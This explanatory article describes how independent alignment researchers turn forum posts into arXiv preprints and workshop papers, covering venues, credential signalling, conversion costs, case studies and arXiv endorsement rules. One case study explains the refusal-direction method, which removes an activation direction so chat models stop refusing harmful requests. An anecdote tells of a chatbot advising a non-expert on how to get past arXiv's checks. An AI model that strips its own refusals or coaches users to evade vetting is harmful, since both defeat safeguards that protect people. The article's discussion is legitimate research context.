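# Workshop papers and arXiv preprints as entry credentials for independent alignment researchers

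## What are forum posts, preprints and workshop papers, and why do independent researchers want them?

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and to keep those systems under human control as they grow more capable. Most professional alignment researchers work at AI companies, universities, nonprofit research groups or government institutes. Others, usually called independent researchers, live on grants or savings, or do their research in the evenings after another job.

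Independent alignment researchers tend to publish first on web forums, especially LessWrong, a site whose users have long discussed the risks of AI. Some then rewrite a post as a scientific paper. They put the paper on arXiv (pronounced "archive"), a free repository where machine-learning researchers routinely post their work, or send it to a workshop, a one-topic event that runs alongside a large machine-learning conference. The finding is often the same, but a paper is easier for other scientists to cite and can serve as a credential, meaning evidence of ability that a stranger can check quickly. This matters a good deal to researchers with no employer or supervisor to vouch for them.

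### One result in four forms

Suppose an independent researcher has finished a small experiment in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. The researcher switched off one component of a language model small enough to run on a single graphics card, and the model stopped closing the brackets it opened. When the researcher switched the component back on, the model closed its brackets again. The result is modest, and the researcher has some charts and code to support it.

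A forum post is research published on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, the EA Forum (the discussion site of the effective altruism movement) or a personal blog, and it is the quickest way to make research public. Nobody checks a blog post before it goes up. LessWrong moderators review new users' submissions and reject some of them, and *[New] Rejected Content Section* lists the standard reasons they send to authors. The Alignment Forum, a narrower site run by the same team, is stricter. In 2021, according to *Welcome & FAQ!*, only 50 to 100 members could post there directly. Anyone else could submit a post and get a decision within three days, and the post went up on LessWrong in the meantime, whatever the decision. Most of the scrutiny comes after publication, from commenters and readers' votes.

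A researcher can edit a forum post at any time. This makes it easy to fix mistakes, but the text may change after someone has cited it. A researcher who posts the bracket experiment can still submit it to a conference, because conferences accept work that is already on a website.

A preprint is a paper that its author makes public without waiting for peer review, in which other specialists read it closely and judge whether its claims are sound. A first-time author on arXiv may need an established arXiv author to endorse them. Volunteer experts, called moderators, then check that the submission is of a type arXiv accepts, on topic and scholarly in form. In *Moderating principles* (2022), the moderator of arXiv's section on computation and language described the job as "vetting and triage" and wrote that there is "essentially no quality control".

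The bracket example shows how moderation differs from peer review. A moderator checks whether the document looks like a research article and belongs under machine learning. A peer reviewer should check whether switching off another, randomly chosen component would have done the same damage. If it would, the result is worthless, though a moderator could properly have let the paper through. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, said in CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026) that moderators mostly glance at the title and abstract, although new authors get a closer look.

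Moderation is fast when the moderator finds nothing to question. Under the timetable in *Availability of submissions*, a paper submitted before 14:00 on a Tuesday, New York time, goes public at 20:00 that evening, while one submitted on a Friday morning goes public on Sunday. A hold for further checks can delay this. When arXiv announces the paper, it also assigns a permanent identifier. *Submission Version Availability* explains that the author can replace the text later, but each replacement gets a new version number and the old versions stay public. Readers can therefore cite the exact version they read. Even withdrawing the paper does not remove earlier versions.

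A workshop paper must be accepted by reviewers who know the topic. Each workshop has its own organisers, call for papers and reviewers, and the host conference chooses which proposed workshops to accept. NeurIPS (2026), one of the three leading machine-learning conferences along with ICML and ICLR, received 477 workshop proposals for its December 2026 meetings in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta, and accepted 102. The bracket experiment would fit the topics of at least two of them, "Interpretability as a Science" in Sydney and "Interpretability for Discovery" in Atlanta.

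In *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026*, Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues describe workshops as an informal venue for work in progress. They ask organisers to find enough reviewers for every paper to get three reviews, with nobody reviewing more than three papers. They suggest a submission date of 29 August and require decisions by 29 September, which leaves about a month for review. The papers can be short. The 2024 *[call for papers] Neurips safe generative AI workshop* asked for four to eight pages.

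All NeurIPS workshop papers are non-archival. An archival paper appears in a conference's formal proceedings or a journal and counts as published, so the author cannot submit it as new work to another such venue. A non-archival paper is left out of the proceedings, and the author can usually extend it, correct it and submit it to a conference later. A preprint is not archival in this sense, even though arXiv keeps it permanently. One drawback is that a workshop paper has no proceedings entry to cite. NeurIPS lets workshop organisers decide whether to keep accepted papers public, and other researchers may cite the arXiv version instead, if there is one.

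The fourth form is a paper in the main track, the conference's competitive, fully reviewed programme. Reviewing is double-blind, so reviewers do not see who wrote the paper and authors do not learn who reviewed it. The NeurIPS handbook for authors and reviewers limits the main text to nine pages and requires a long checklist on matters such as reproducibility. Authors can answer the reviews in writing, but they cannot upload a revised paper until after acceptance. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* set the deadline for 6 May and decisions for 24 September, twenty weeks later. The year before, the main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions, or 24.52%, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

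A main-track paper is archival. The author revises it once in response to the reviews and may make minor changes for a short time after the conference, after which the published version is final. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers. At least one author has to register for the conference, and NeurIPS can revoke an acceptance if no author presents the work in person. Attending is expensive for someone without a travel budget.

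Authors can use more than one of these forms for the same paper. NeurIPS allows a paper under main-track review to be public as a preprint and to be submitted to non-archival workshops at the same time. A reader of the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* asked whether an alignment paper had broken the rules by going to ICLR in September 2024 and to a NeurIPS workshop two weeks later. The reader was told that this is normal, and that a workshop is a good way to find an audience with a special interest in the topic. In 2026, however, workshop submissions were due before the main track announced its decisions, and Zamzmi and colleagues do not want work from the main conference to appear in workshops. An author who got into both would presumably have had to give up the workshop place.

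### Why alignment research started on forums

Alignment researchers started using forums partly by choice. *AI Alignment Forum*, an entry in the EA Forum's wiki, traces the site back to the Agent Foundations Forum of about 2015, which the present forum replaced on 29 October 2018. The entry quotes the founders as writing that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal, but that they thought an online forum offered much faster and more comprehensive peer review. *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018) also names a core goal of making it easier for new people to start doing technical research.

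A forum post can draw useful criticism within hours, while a main-track paper waits for months. The claim that posts also get comprehensive review is much weaker, because no editor assigns anyone to read them. *An Alignment Journal*, written by the founders of a planned alignment journal, argues that preprints and forum posts rarely get deep expert review unless they are very popular. The founders have an interest in promoting their journal, but their explanation is plausible. Readers go where there is already discussion, so a careful post by an unknown author may get few votes and no comments.

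Forum users disagree about the value of peer review. Krueger's *Publish or perish*, a LessWrong post, urged alignment researchers to write for academic venues. One commenter, who had moved from neuroscience, called the wait for peer review an "insane slowdown". Another, who writes for both forums and academic venues, replied to the forum's defenders that it is easy to mistake one's work for progress when reviewers would quickly find it half thought out, or a repeat of something its author had never read. The same commenter conceded that a researcher can do well without peer-reviewed papers, but thought it hard for people early in their careers to be taken seriously without "some more legible record". That would hold even if forum review were excellent, since a hiring manager who has never used LessWrong cannot tell what 80 votes there are worth.

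Meanwhile the large conferences were adding workshops on safety. ICLR hosted one called Safe ML in 2019. According to the Future of Life Institute's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019), only five of the workshop's 35 accepted papers dealt with long-term safety or value alignment, the subjects that filled the Alignment Forum, and the rest were about nearer-term problems. NeurIPS hosted an ML Safety Workshop in 2022 that named alignment as one of its topics. Its organisers advertised it on LessWrong, and *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* briefly explains what an academic workshop is, which suggests that they expected many of their readers not to know. The Safe Generative AI workshop followed in 2024, and the 2026 list includes the third edition of a workshop on the safety and security of AI agents. A forum author can now submit to several such workshops every year. A dedicated journal may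 follow, as *An Alignment Journal* announces plans for one with rapid peer review by paid reviewers.

### What a credential tells a stranger

Several kinds of organisations may look through an independent researcher's record. AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind hire for their safety teams, and nonprofit research groups hire too. Fellowships such as MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, which are fixed-term research programmes with a mentor, select from written applications. University departments read the record when someone applies for a doctorate, and grant-makers read it before they fund someone's time. Governments now also hire and fund researchers in this field. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025 and has since announced its first 60 grants, with total support for alignment research reaching £27 million.

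Few of these readers have time to study every applicant's work in detail, so they look for signals. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence worked out when a signal is informative, using education as the example. Suppose being taken for a strong candidate is worth *B* to anybody, and the time, money and failed attempts needed to earn a credential add up to *c*ₛ for a strong candidate and *c*w for a weak one. If *c*ₛ < *B* < *c*w, strong candidates will go after the credential and weak ones will not. An employer can then infer ability from the credential, even if earning it taught the candidate nothing. If both totals fall below *B*, everybody gets the credential and the employer learns nothing from it.

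Real credentials sort people less cleanly than that, but the same logic applies. In an invented example, 20 of 100 applicants are strong, and 60% of the strong ones and 15% of the others have a workshop paper. That makes 12 strong holders and 12 weaker ones, so having a paper raises the chance that an applicant is strong from 20% to 50%. If papers become easier to produce, and 90% of the strong applicants and 60% of the others have one, there are 18 strong holders and 48 weaker ones. A paper is then less useful to its holder, because it raises the chance only to about 27%. Lacking one also becomes more damaging, because the share of strong applicants among those without a paper falls from about 11% to about 6%.

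Language models make it easy to produce fluent, properly formatted text, and Sigurðsson expects many papers "that are correct but that nobody cares about". He also recalled that arXiv's early users were professionals with reputations to lose, which kept standards up. An unknown author has much less reputation to lose, so readers cannot rely on that safeguard. LessWrong has responded to the increase in generated text by requiring authors to put anything a language model wrote in a marked block. In the discussion of *New LessWrong editor also an update to our LLM policy*, one author of widely read posts objected that the block covers text with very different amounts of human work, and that readers will take it as a sign of "slop" to ignore.

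That complaint applies to labels in general. "Posted on arXiv" and "accepted at a workshop" are labels that mean a piece of work passed a certain check. Anyone with the right training can judge the experiment directly. An interpretability researcher could spend an afternoon downloading the bracket code, switching off a few other components and finding out whether the result still holds. It would then hardly matter to them whether they had found the code through a forum post or a workshop paper. A recruiter without the training or the time has to rely on the label. How often employers are in that position is a separate and partly empirical question.

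## What does it take to turn a forum project into a citable paper?

Turning a forum post into a paper takes scientific work, which makes the result more likely to be true. The author has to decide exactly what the result is, find out whether somebody else got there first, and run the checks that a sceptical reader would ask for. The author also has to put the work into the form that machine-learning researchers expect, which is mostly clerical and doesn't make the result more likely to be true.

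*Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (Nanda, 2025) covers both jobs in detail. Neel Nanda has supervised more than 20 papers and runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, so the advice suits interpretability best. Nanda also admits that he cares more about finding the truth than about getting papers into conferences.

### Checking the result

The author starts by narrowing the claim. A forum post about the bracket experiment might describe everything the researcher tried, but Nanda wants a paper to make one to three specific claims, and tells authors to cut whatever doesn't support them or move it to an appendix. Wider claims need more evidence. A researcher with a single graphics card can establish, with one trustworthy experiment, that a particular model needs a particular component to close brackets. It would be more interesting to claim that language models in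 general have a bracket-closing component, but the researcher would have to test many of them.

The next step is a literature search, which the researcher should have done before starting, so that the paper can state precisely what is new. Nanda once studied a small model that had learned to play the board game Othello. An earlier team had already shown that a non-linear probe, a small network trained to read another network's internal state, could recover the position on the board. Nanda showed that a simpler, linear probe could do it too. That was worth publishing, but the paper had to credit the earlier team with discovering the board inside the model. Nanda warns that readers may find the same result modest or arrogant depending on how the paper separates its contribution from earlier work.

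A baseline is whatever the author compares the result with. For the bracket experiment, that is the effect of switching off some other component. If the paper proposes a new method, the baseline should be the best existing method, properly tuned. Nanda complains that authors often show only that their method gets decent results, so readers can't tell whether to use it. Authors also tend to put more effort into their own method than into the baseline.

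Statistical tests matter most when the author has searched for an effect. Suppose the bracket component is an attention head, a unit that moves information between words, and the researcher found it by testing all 144 heads in the small version of GPT-2. If no head had any effect, about seven would still pass the usual threshold of p < 0.05 by chance (144 × 0.05 = 7.2). At p < 0.001, the expected number of false positives drops to 0.14. For exploratory work like this, Nanda recommends doubting anything weaker than p < 0.001, and cites a study of 103 attempts to replicate psychology findings. Findings with p-values of 0.005 or below replicated 74% of the time, and those between 0.005 and 0.05 only 28%. Those percentages may not carry over to machine learning, where such tests are fairly rare.

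The author should also rerun the key experiments, preferably with freshly written code. Nanda suggests verifying at least three quarters of the experiments in the paper. Rerunning experiments does not catch every error. In one project, Nanda predicted which algorithm a small network would learn, and the experiments seemed to confirm this. Researchers later found that the network used a different algorithm based on the same branch of mathematics.

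Cases like that are a good reason to write an honest limitations section. The bracket paper might say that it tested only one model and only round brackets, and that it does not establish how the component works. Nanda thinks better of papers that admit such limitations early, but is unsure whether doing so helps or hurts with reviewers.

None of these steps requires a paper. The researcher could do all of them and put the results in a forum post.

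### Structure, typesetting, code and credit

Forum posts often follow the order in which the author found things out. A paper states the conclusion in the abstract, expands on it in the introduction, and then gives the methods and results. Since most readers stop early, Nanda half-jokingly tells authors to spend as much time on the abstract as on the introduction, the figures, or everything else put together. Restructuring does not change the result, but an author who cannot explain the main claim to a colleague in two sentences may find that the project does not have one.

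The standard structure also leaves little room for hunches, false starts and advice on getting the experiment to work, which Nanda considers some of the most valuable products of a project. Nanda suggests putting them in an appendix or a blog post alongside the paper, so an author who converts a forum post into a paper has a reason to keep the post.

Typesetting is the most cosmetic step. Machine-learning researchers write in LaTeX, a system that turns marked-up text into a PDF, and the big conferences supply templates for it. A forum author has to move the equations and figures into this format and turn the links into proper references. The references can improve the work because they let readers trace each borrowed idea. In 2022 Nanda paid someone about $200 to put a single post into LaTeX, and arXiv rejected it anyway.

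Releasing the code is much more useful. Nanda advises authors to check that it runs on a fresh machine, write instructions, and include a notebook that walks through the main experiment. For the bracket paper, the notebook would load the model, switch off the component and print what happens, so a sceptic could check the result much more quickly.

Authors also need to agree on whose names go on the paper, and in what order. In machine learning the first author has usually done most of the work. Forum projects can make this awkward, because one person may have had the idea, another may have written it up, and a commenter may have spotted the decisive flaw. Credit is easier to settle before anyone uploads the paper. On arXiv any author can submit, and the others can use a password to link the paper to their own accounts.

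Finally, the submitter chooses a subject class, or section of arXiv, which affects who sees the paper. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has advised against filing technical work only under artificial intelligence (cs.AI). He recommends machine learning (cs.LG), language (cs.CL) or computer vision (cs.CV) for deep-learning papers, and computers and society (cs.CY) for conceptual or philosophical ones. An author can list a paper in several classes, but David Holmes, a mathematician with 28 arXiv papers at the time, advised against adding many, because the moderators of every class may then examine it.

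### The case for arXiv and the hours it takes

Hendrycks and Holmes gave this advice in August 2022, in a discussion started by an Alignment Forum post, which argued that alignment researchers should put more of their forum posts on arXiv. Papers on arXiv appear in Google Scholar, the search engine that most scientists use, and in newsletters that list new preprints. Google Scholar also displays each paper's citation count, which may attract more readers, some of whom will cite the paper in turn. The post added that people writing machine-learning papers and Wikipedia articles would rather cite arXiv than a forum, and that a preprint makes it harder for somebody else to claim the idea.

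Despite its less cautious opening, the post said that most LessWrong posts should stay off arXiv, and that a preprint makes most sense when the author wants readers outside the forums. One commenter saw little benefit beyond status, since a search for an AI safety topic already brings up forum posts first and a web page is easier to read than a PDF. That is true for people who search the open web, but another commenter, who used to prepare summaries of evidence for governments and companies, reported almost always leaving out anything that Google Scholar and the publication databases did not list.

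Holmes reported spending less than 15 minutes on a typical submission, and the guess in the original post was less than an hour if everything went well. Both figures are for a paper that has already been written. David Manheim, who had helped turn three forum projects into preprints, gave estimates for the whole process, and Issa Rice, the co-author of one of those preprints, had kept a log.

| Project | Work before the conversion | Work on the conversion |
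|---|---|---|
| Types of Goodhart's law (preprint 2018) | Well under 300 hours on the post, plus much earlier thinking and about 50 hours of discussion | About 100 hours, shared among several people |
| Arguments for research on highly reliable AI designs (preprint 2022) | Perhaps under 20 hours of writing | Rice: 89 hours. Manheim: 20 to 60 hours |
| A model of risks from advanced AI (preprint 2022) | Between 1,000 and 3,000 hours for the whole project | A few dozen hours of paid editing, at a couple of thousand dollars |

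The second row is the most informative because part of it comes from a log. Manheim had guessed that the conversion took about 100 hours and was surprised to find that the two authors had spent closer to 150. The paper took them at least five times as long as Rice had spent writing the post, although most of the reading and thinking behind the post had happened during another project. Manheim thought that much of the extra time had gone into worthwhile additional text, figures and citations, but that changing to a scholarly style and struggling with LaTeX's margins and drawing tools had added nothing of substance.

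A total of 150 hours is nearly four weeks of full-time work, which fits Nanda's advice to stop experimenting and start writing about a month before a conference deadline. Someone who does research for ten hours a week alongside another job would need 15 weeks.

In the same discussion, Hendrycks suggested as a rule of thumb that a post probably does not belong on arXiv unless its content took more than 300 hours to create, not counting the time needed to convert it into a paper. Hendrycks worried about annoying the moderators, who had told some professors that they would probably reject work at the level of an undergraduate team project, and added that a researcher's first project is usually not good enough. Manheim strongly agreed that the best forum research belonged on arXiv, but gave examples that fit the 300-hour rule badly. The paper by Rice and Manheim took about 170 hours, not counting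 earlier thinking. The Goodhart post also took far less than 300 hours, though Manheim estimated that the thinking and conversations before it took much more than that.

So the rule depends heavily on what an author counts as work. It is also based on effort, which a moderator cannot see. A beginner could spend 300 hours on a result that any specialist would have predicted. The useful part of Hendrycks's advice is the warning that correct formatting and a relevant topic do not turn a small project into a paper.

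### Posts that became papers, and one that did not

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stands for once people optimise it. At the end of 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a forum post that divided the law into four types. Manheim, who had blogged about the same subject, pushed for a paper, and the preprint appeared in March 2018.

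MIRI's *New paper* (2018) restates the original post, so comparing the two shows what the conversion changed. In the simplest of the four types, the proxy *U* equals the true goal *V* plus some noise *X*, so picking the highest *U* also picks a lot of noise. If *V* and *X* are normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, something that scores 4 on the proxy has an average true value of only 2. Garrabrant illustrated this with basketball, where height helps but a random seven-foot person would probably lose to the best player who is six foot three.

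Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, kept the noise model, dropped the basketball example, and added a more formal framework. In this framework, a regulator who cannot observe the goal accepts every option whose measured score reaches some threshold. The paper also divides the original types further. Garrabrant's one causal type, in which somebody raises the proxy without affecting the goal, becomes three, two of which the paper illustrates with a teacher. If the teacher trains pupils in general test-taking, scores on two tests may both rise but predict each other less well. If the teacher changes the grades, the scores stop measuring learning. The paper also describes errors that look causal but belong to one of the other types. Manheim has said that part of the work went into points of disagreement with the original post. Turning the post into a paper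 therefore changed the theory as well as its presentation.

Turning the taxonomy into a paper also changed who got the credit. In the announcement, Garrabrant says that Manheim "helped write up my taxonomy", and the paper attributes the four types to Garrabrant. But Manheim is the first author, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) credits the four types to "Manheim and Garrabrant", following the names on the taxonomy paper.

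By Manheim's count in 2022, the preprint had collected 7 citations in its first year and 50 more since. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), which had European Research Council funding, still cited it. IDEAS, an index of economics research, also lists the preprint by Manheim and Garrabrant and provides a ready-made citation. But in May 2026 CitEc's *David Manheim*, a profile built on economics papers, showed only 21 citations for all of Manheim's work. Because counts differ by source, an applicant who quotes one should say where it comes from.

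The 2018 preprint listed no institution for Manheim. DBLP, a computer science bibliography, lists a 2019 journal article by Manheim alone on related failures in systems with several agents, and CitEc now gives Manheim's affiliation as the Technion in Israel. The preprint may have helped Manheim, but Garrabrant already worked at MIRI and hardly needed it.

The 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues also began on the forums. A language model seems to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In December 2022 a team at the company Conjecture posted an interim report on using sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts. A sparse autoencoder turns the model's internal state *x* into a long list of feature strengths *c*, most of them zero, and then rebuilds *x* from the list. Training minimises ‖*x*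 − *x̂*‖² + α‖*c*‖₁, where *x̂* is the rebuilt state. The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once.

The interim report relied mainly on artificial data, for which the researchers knew the right answer. Cunningham's team applied the method to real language models and compared its features with those from several standard techniques as baselines. They posted the preprint in September 2023, and ICLR accepted the paper for its 2024 main track. By May 2024 Cunningham had co-authored an Anthropic paper that applied sparse autoencoders to one of the company's models.

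"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" took less time. Andy Arditi and colleagues posted a first version on the forums in April 2024 and the preprint on arXiv in June, and NeurIPS accepted it for the main track that year. They averaged a chat model's internal states over harmful requests and subtracted the average over harmless ones. The difference is a direction *r* in the model's internal space. When they removed this direction from every state (*x* − (*x*·*r*)*r*, with *r* scaled to length one), the model largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the model refused harmless requests. The paper reports both effects for 13 models.

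Nanda, a co-author, uses the paper as an example of how hard it can be to say what is new. Researchers already knew that models represent many concepts as directions, and that retraining could easily remove a model's refusals. The new finding was that a single direction controlled refusal and researchers could use it to disable refusals cheaply. Others had tried something similar, so the paper had to show that its effects were larger and held in more models. Arditi later joined the Anthropic Fellows Program and co-wrote a 2025 paper on directions that correspond to a model's character traits.

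Cunningham and Arditi both did their work in MATS, with mentors who were already well known in interpretability, so their careers don't prove that converting a post into a paper leads to a job. An employer could have learned about them from the mentor, the fellowship, the forum post or the paper, and we can't tell from the dates which one mattered.

A forum post can become a standard reference without being turned into a paper, as the logit lens did. A language model processes text in layers, and normally only the last layer's output is converted into probabilities for the next word. In August 2020, a pseudonymous LessWrong user called nostalgebraist described applying the same conversion to GPT-2's earlier layers to see what the model was predicting partway through its calculation. The results often looked like rough guesses that improved from layer to layer. Researchers have cited the post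 ever since. In 2023, Nora Belrose and colleagues published a corrected version, the tuned lens, which trains a small adjustment for each layer because the original works badly on some models.

The logit lens had advantages that most posts lack. Its name is memorable, and anyone who can load a language model can try it in a few lines of code, so readers didn't have to trust the author. It is a less useful example for job seekers because its author is pseudonymous, and citations to a pseudonym help applicants only if they are willing to reveal their identity.

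These cases are all famous, which makes them a biased sample, since people rarely write retrospectives about preprints that few have read. Manheim's record shows the range slightly better because it includes disappointments. In August 2022 the Goodhart paper had 57 citations, while the other two conversions in the table had none that Google had indexed, though they were only months old. Manheim also regretted posting a fourth paper, on safety limits for automated systems, because a better literature search would have shown that other people's work had already superseded it.

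### What AI tools have changed by 2026

The hours in the table date from before ChatGPT, and the clerical hours have shrunk the most since then. A language model can now convert a forum post to LaTeX, format the references and redraw a diagram in minutes. Nanda paid $200 for this work, and Manheim considered it worthless to the research.

AI tools have also made the checks easier. In 2025 Nanda recommended language models for a first pass through the literature and for learning the statistics. Coding agents can write the extra baselines, repeat an experiment on several models, and test whether the released code runs on a clean machine. They can also handle much harder work than the bracket experiment. Import AI (2026) reported in August that Locus, a research agent from the startup Intology, had set a record of 44.7% on PostTrainBench, a test of how well AI systems can improve an existing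 language model. Locus also beat the human baseline when it used a great deal of computing power.

The remaining work is mostly judgement. The author has to decide which claim to make and notice when a comparison is unfair. A language model's literature search can miss the one paper that matters or describe it wrongly, so the author should still open every paper in the reference list. An agent that runs 40 versions of an experiment also makes the problem of the 144 heads worse, unless the author keeps count of the failures.

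The riskiest way to save time with a language model is to have it write the prose. Nanda suggests asking a model for a first draft to get past writer's block, but tells authors not to copy it into the paper. In *Raemon's shortform*, Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, estimated that the site's moderators reject more than half of the new users they process, and probably more than three quarters, for "LLM slop". A newcomer who ran a real experiment but had a chatbot write it up may therefore never get as far as turning it into a paper.

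### Lost research time and the taste of reviewers

The main objection to turning a project into a paper is that the author could spend the time on research instead. In the forum debate over academic publishing, one alignment researcher argued that for some people and projects, getting results into a machine-learning conference would cut real progress by half or more, especially if the conference influenced the choice of topic. The researcher had worked on alignment full-time for two years without a peer-reviewed paper on it, and had reached plenty of neuroscientists by contacting them directly. Manheim replied that few people are that good at promoting their own work, and that for the rest a paper is an easier way to reach people.

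They also disagreed about whose benefit to count. Manheim pointed out that most of the value of a publication goes to other people, who can build on it. If each author weighs the 150 hours only against the personal reward, the field will get too few papers. The other researcher answered that academics who work on alignment already carry the best ideas to their colleagues, so the field does not need everyone to do it. That may work for ideas already popular on the forums, but it does little for an unknown author whose post nobody has read.

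The worry about topics is harder to dismiss. Nanda complains that reviewers prize novelty, which rewards ambitious but shaky claims over careful ones. A solid replication or a negative result can teach the field more than a new method and still be harder to publish. Pressure from funders would make this worse. One academic in the debate suggested, at least half seriously, that funders should pay forum researchers only if they produce work that outsiders can recognise. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate what tends to happen under such rules with a story, possibly a legend, in which the British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. A researcher whose grant depends on papers will likewise look for topics that easily yield papers.

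This objection applies much more to conferences than to arXiv, where no reviewer has to like the topic. Manheim advised newcomers to start with arXiv papers for roughly this reason, since they bring many of the benefits without the burden of review, though also with less feedback. Nanda, who prefers writing blog posts, advises mentees to spend most of a project doing the best science they can and to package it for a conference only at the end. If the packaging makes the paper worse, they can undo those changes before putting it on arXiv.

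People usually answer the complaint about lost time by saying that writing up is itself research, because it exposes mistakes. Nanda says he has often understood an idea properly only after writing it down, and Manheim finds that reviewed papers demand clearer thinking than forum posts. Both are describing their own experience, and both have benefited from publishing papers. Still, the Goodhart paper supports their view, because writing it revealed distinctions that were not in the post.

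The reply is convincing for the narrowed claim, the literature search and the baselines, but it does not justify an afternoon spent on margins. If an author only wanted to find out whether the bracket result is true, it would be sensible to stop after the checks, publish a much better forum post and save the remaining hours. But it is easy to put off a tedious baseline when no paper depends on it.

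## How does an author without an institution get endorsed on arXiv?

Before arXiv takes someone's first paper in a subject, it can require the author to get an endorsement from an established arXiv author. arXiv introduced this requirement in January 2004. It applies subject by subject, so an astronomer with ten arXiv papers may still need an endorsement to post one on machine learning. Endorsing somebody is free and can take a few minutes, but independent researchers often have to ask a stranger because they don't have a doctoral student's option of asking a supervisor.

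arXiv wants everything on the site to be of interest to working scientists, and asking one of them to vouch for a newcomer is much cheaper than peer review. People who can't get an endorsement can still publish on their own websites or submit to a journal. An alignment researcher in that position could also leave the work on a forum or send it straight to a workshop, since workshops don't ask for an arXiv endorsement.

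### From registration to a vote

The author registers an account, with an institutional email address if they have one, then starts a submission and picks a subject class. If the account needs an endorsement, arXiv emails the author a request with a six-character code to forward to possible endorsers. Because this email arrives only after the submission is started, it makes sense to start well before the paper has to be public.

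The author then looks for somebody to ask. *Math Endorsement*, arXiv's help page for mathematicians, suggests starting with the recent arXiv papers in the author's own reference list. Each paper's abstract page has a link at the bottom labelled "Which of these authors are endorsers?". The submitter's email address is available under "Submission history". If only a co-author qualifies, the author will have to look for that person's address elsewhere, usually on the first page of the PDF.

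Next, the author sends the request to the possible endorser. arXiv suggests including a link to a scholarly profile or a copy of the paper. An author who doesn't know the endorser should include the paper, because arXiv tells endorsers that they should either know the author or see the paper.

The endorser can enter the code in a form and vote for or against, or ignore the request. arXiv doesn't tell the author how the endorser voted, though the author can sometimes guess. One positive vote is enough for the subject. An older version of the rules also required positive votes to outnumber negative ones. The newer version omits this requirement, but arXiv still records negative votes, which is a good reason to choose endorsers carefully. arXiv also considers it inappropriate to email many people at once or to ask the same person repeatedly.

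With a positive vote, the author can go ahead with the submission, which the moderators may still reject.

### Who can endorse, and what they check

An endorser must have written enough papers in the same endorsement domain, which is the group of arXiv subjects that one endorsement covers. Only papers posted between three months and five years ago count. Computer science requires three papers, which can be from any of its subject classes, so someone with three papers on databases would formally qualify to endorse a paper on interpretability.

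The time limits exclude more people than you might expect. For a request made on 5 December 2026, arXiv would count papers posted between 5 December 2021 and 5 September 2026. The Goodhart paper by Manheim and Garrabrant, posted in March 2018, stopped counting for either of them in 2023. A well-known researcher who has moved to a company that publishes little may therefore be unable to endorse anyone. Someone who posted a third paper in October 2026 will have to wait until January 2027 for it to count.

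Endorsers must also have an active endorsement of their own in the subject and be registered as authors of their papers. Researchers whose co-authors always upload the papers sometimes forget to register. They can do so quickly if they have each paper's password, so a willing endorser whom arXiv lists as ineligible may only need to claim a few papers.

Computer science is a single endorsement domain, so an endorsement for machine learning (cs.LG) should also cover language (cs.CL) and computers and society (cs.CY). A paper filed mainly under statistics would need a separate one. arXiv's newer text for mathematicians uses "categories" where the older text has "domains", so an author who changes subject class should check which endorsement the submission form requires.

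arXiv asks endorsers to check only that the paper suits the subject area. They don't need to read it in detail or verify that it is correct. They should refuse if the author doesn't know the basic facts of the field, or if the work has nothing to do with current research. They should also keep the draft confidential, as a journal reviewer would, and endorse only people who are submitting their own work.

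For the bracket experiment, an endorser would want to see that the author knows what an attention head is and has read some earlier work on switching components off. Like a moderator, the endorser doesn't have to check whether the paper has a proper baseline. An endorsement therefore lets the author post the paper but is weak evidence that the result is right, and the author can't easily show it to an employer because the vote is private.

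### What changed on 21 January 2026

Until 21 January 2026, arXiv usually endorsed newcomers automatically if they had an email address at a known university or research institute. Such an address is no longer enough on its own. According to Jones (2026) in *Science*, first-time authors now need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field.

Institutional email addresses had become a poor way to recognise scientists. ArXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, told Singh (2025) that he had watched his son ask a chatbot, as an experiment, how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes it produced an abstract, a complete LaTeX paper with figures and references, and instructions for submitting to arXiv. When the son asked whether his lack of expertise would be a problem, the chatbot advised him to register with an institutional email address. Singh points out that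 former students and hospital staff can also have such addresses. Singh called for a discussion of sending all first-time authors to human endorsers, and arXiv adopted a similar policy less than three months later.

Some people still qualify automatically, but two accounts of who they are seem to conflict. According to *Math Endorsement*, an author needs both an institutional address and a claimed paper, meaning one that a co-author submitted and the author has since linked to their own account. Jones reports that people who have already posted in the same section of arXiv don't need an endorsement. It is therefore unclear whether someone who has co-written an arXiv paper but has no institution qualifies automatically.

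The two accounts are consistent if Jones means people who submitted a paper themselves. They already have an endorsement in that subject and keep it unless arXiv revokes it. Co-authors who did not submit the paper never needed an endorsement, so they have none to keep. They can claim the paper, but that meets only one of the two conditions, and *Math Endorsement* tells people in this position to switch to an institutional address. Those without one must find a personal endorser before they can submit a paper of their own. This is explicit only for mathematics, but arXiv's January announcement was not limited to one subject, and it would be unwise to assume computer science is more lenient.

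| Author's position | Before 21 January 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional address, no arXiv papers | Usually automatic | Needs a personal endorser |
| Institutional address and a claimed paper in the subject | Usually automatic | May be automatic |
| Claimed paper in the subject, no institutional address | No guarantee of automatic endorsement | Needs a personal endorser |
| No institutional address, no arXiv papers | Needed a personal endorser | Needs a personal endorser |
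| Has already submitted a paper in the subject | Already endorsed | Already endorsed |

As of April 2026, some of arXiv's help text still described the old policy, under which most authors from known institutions were endorsed automatically. An author who is unsure can start a submission to see whether arXiv asks for an endorsement.

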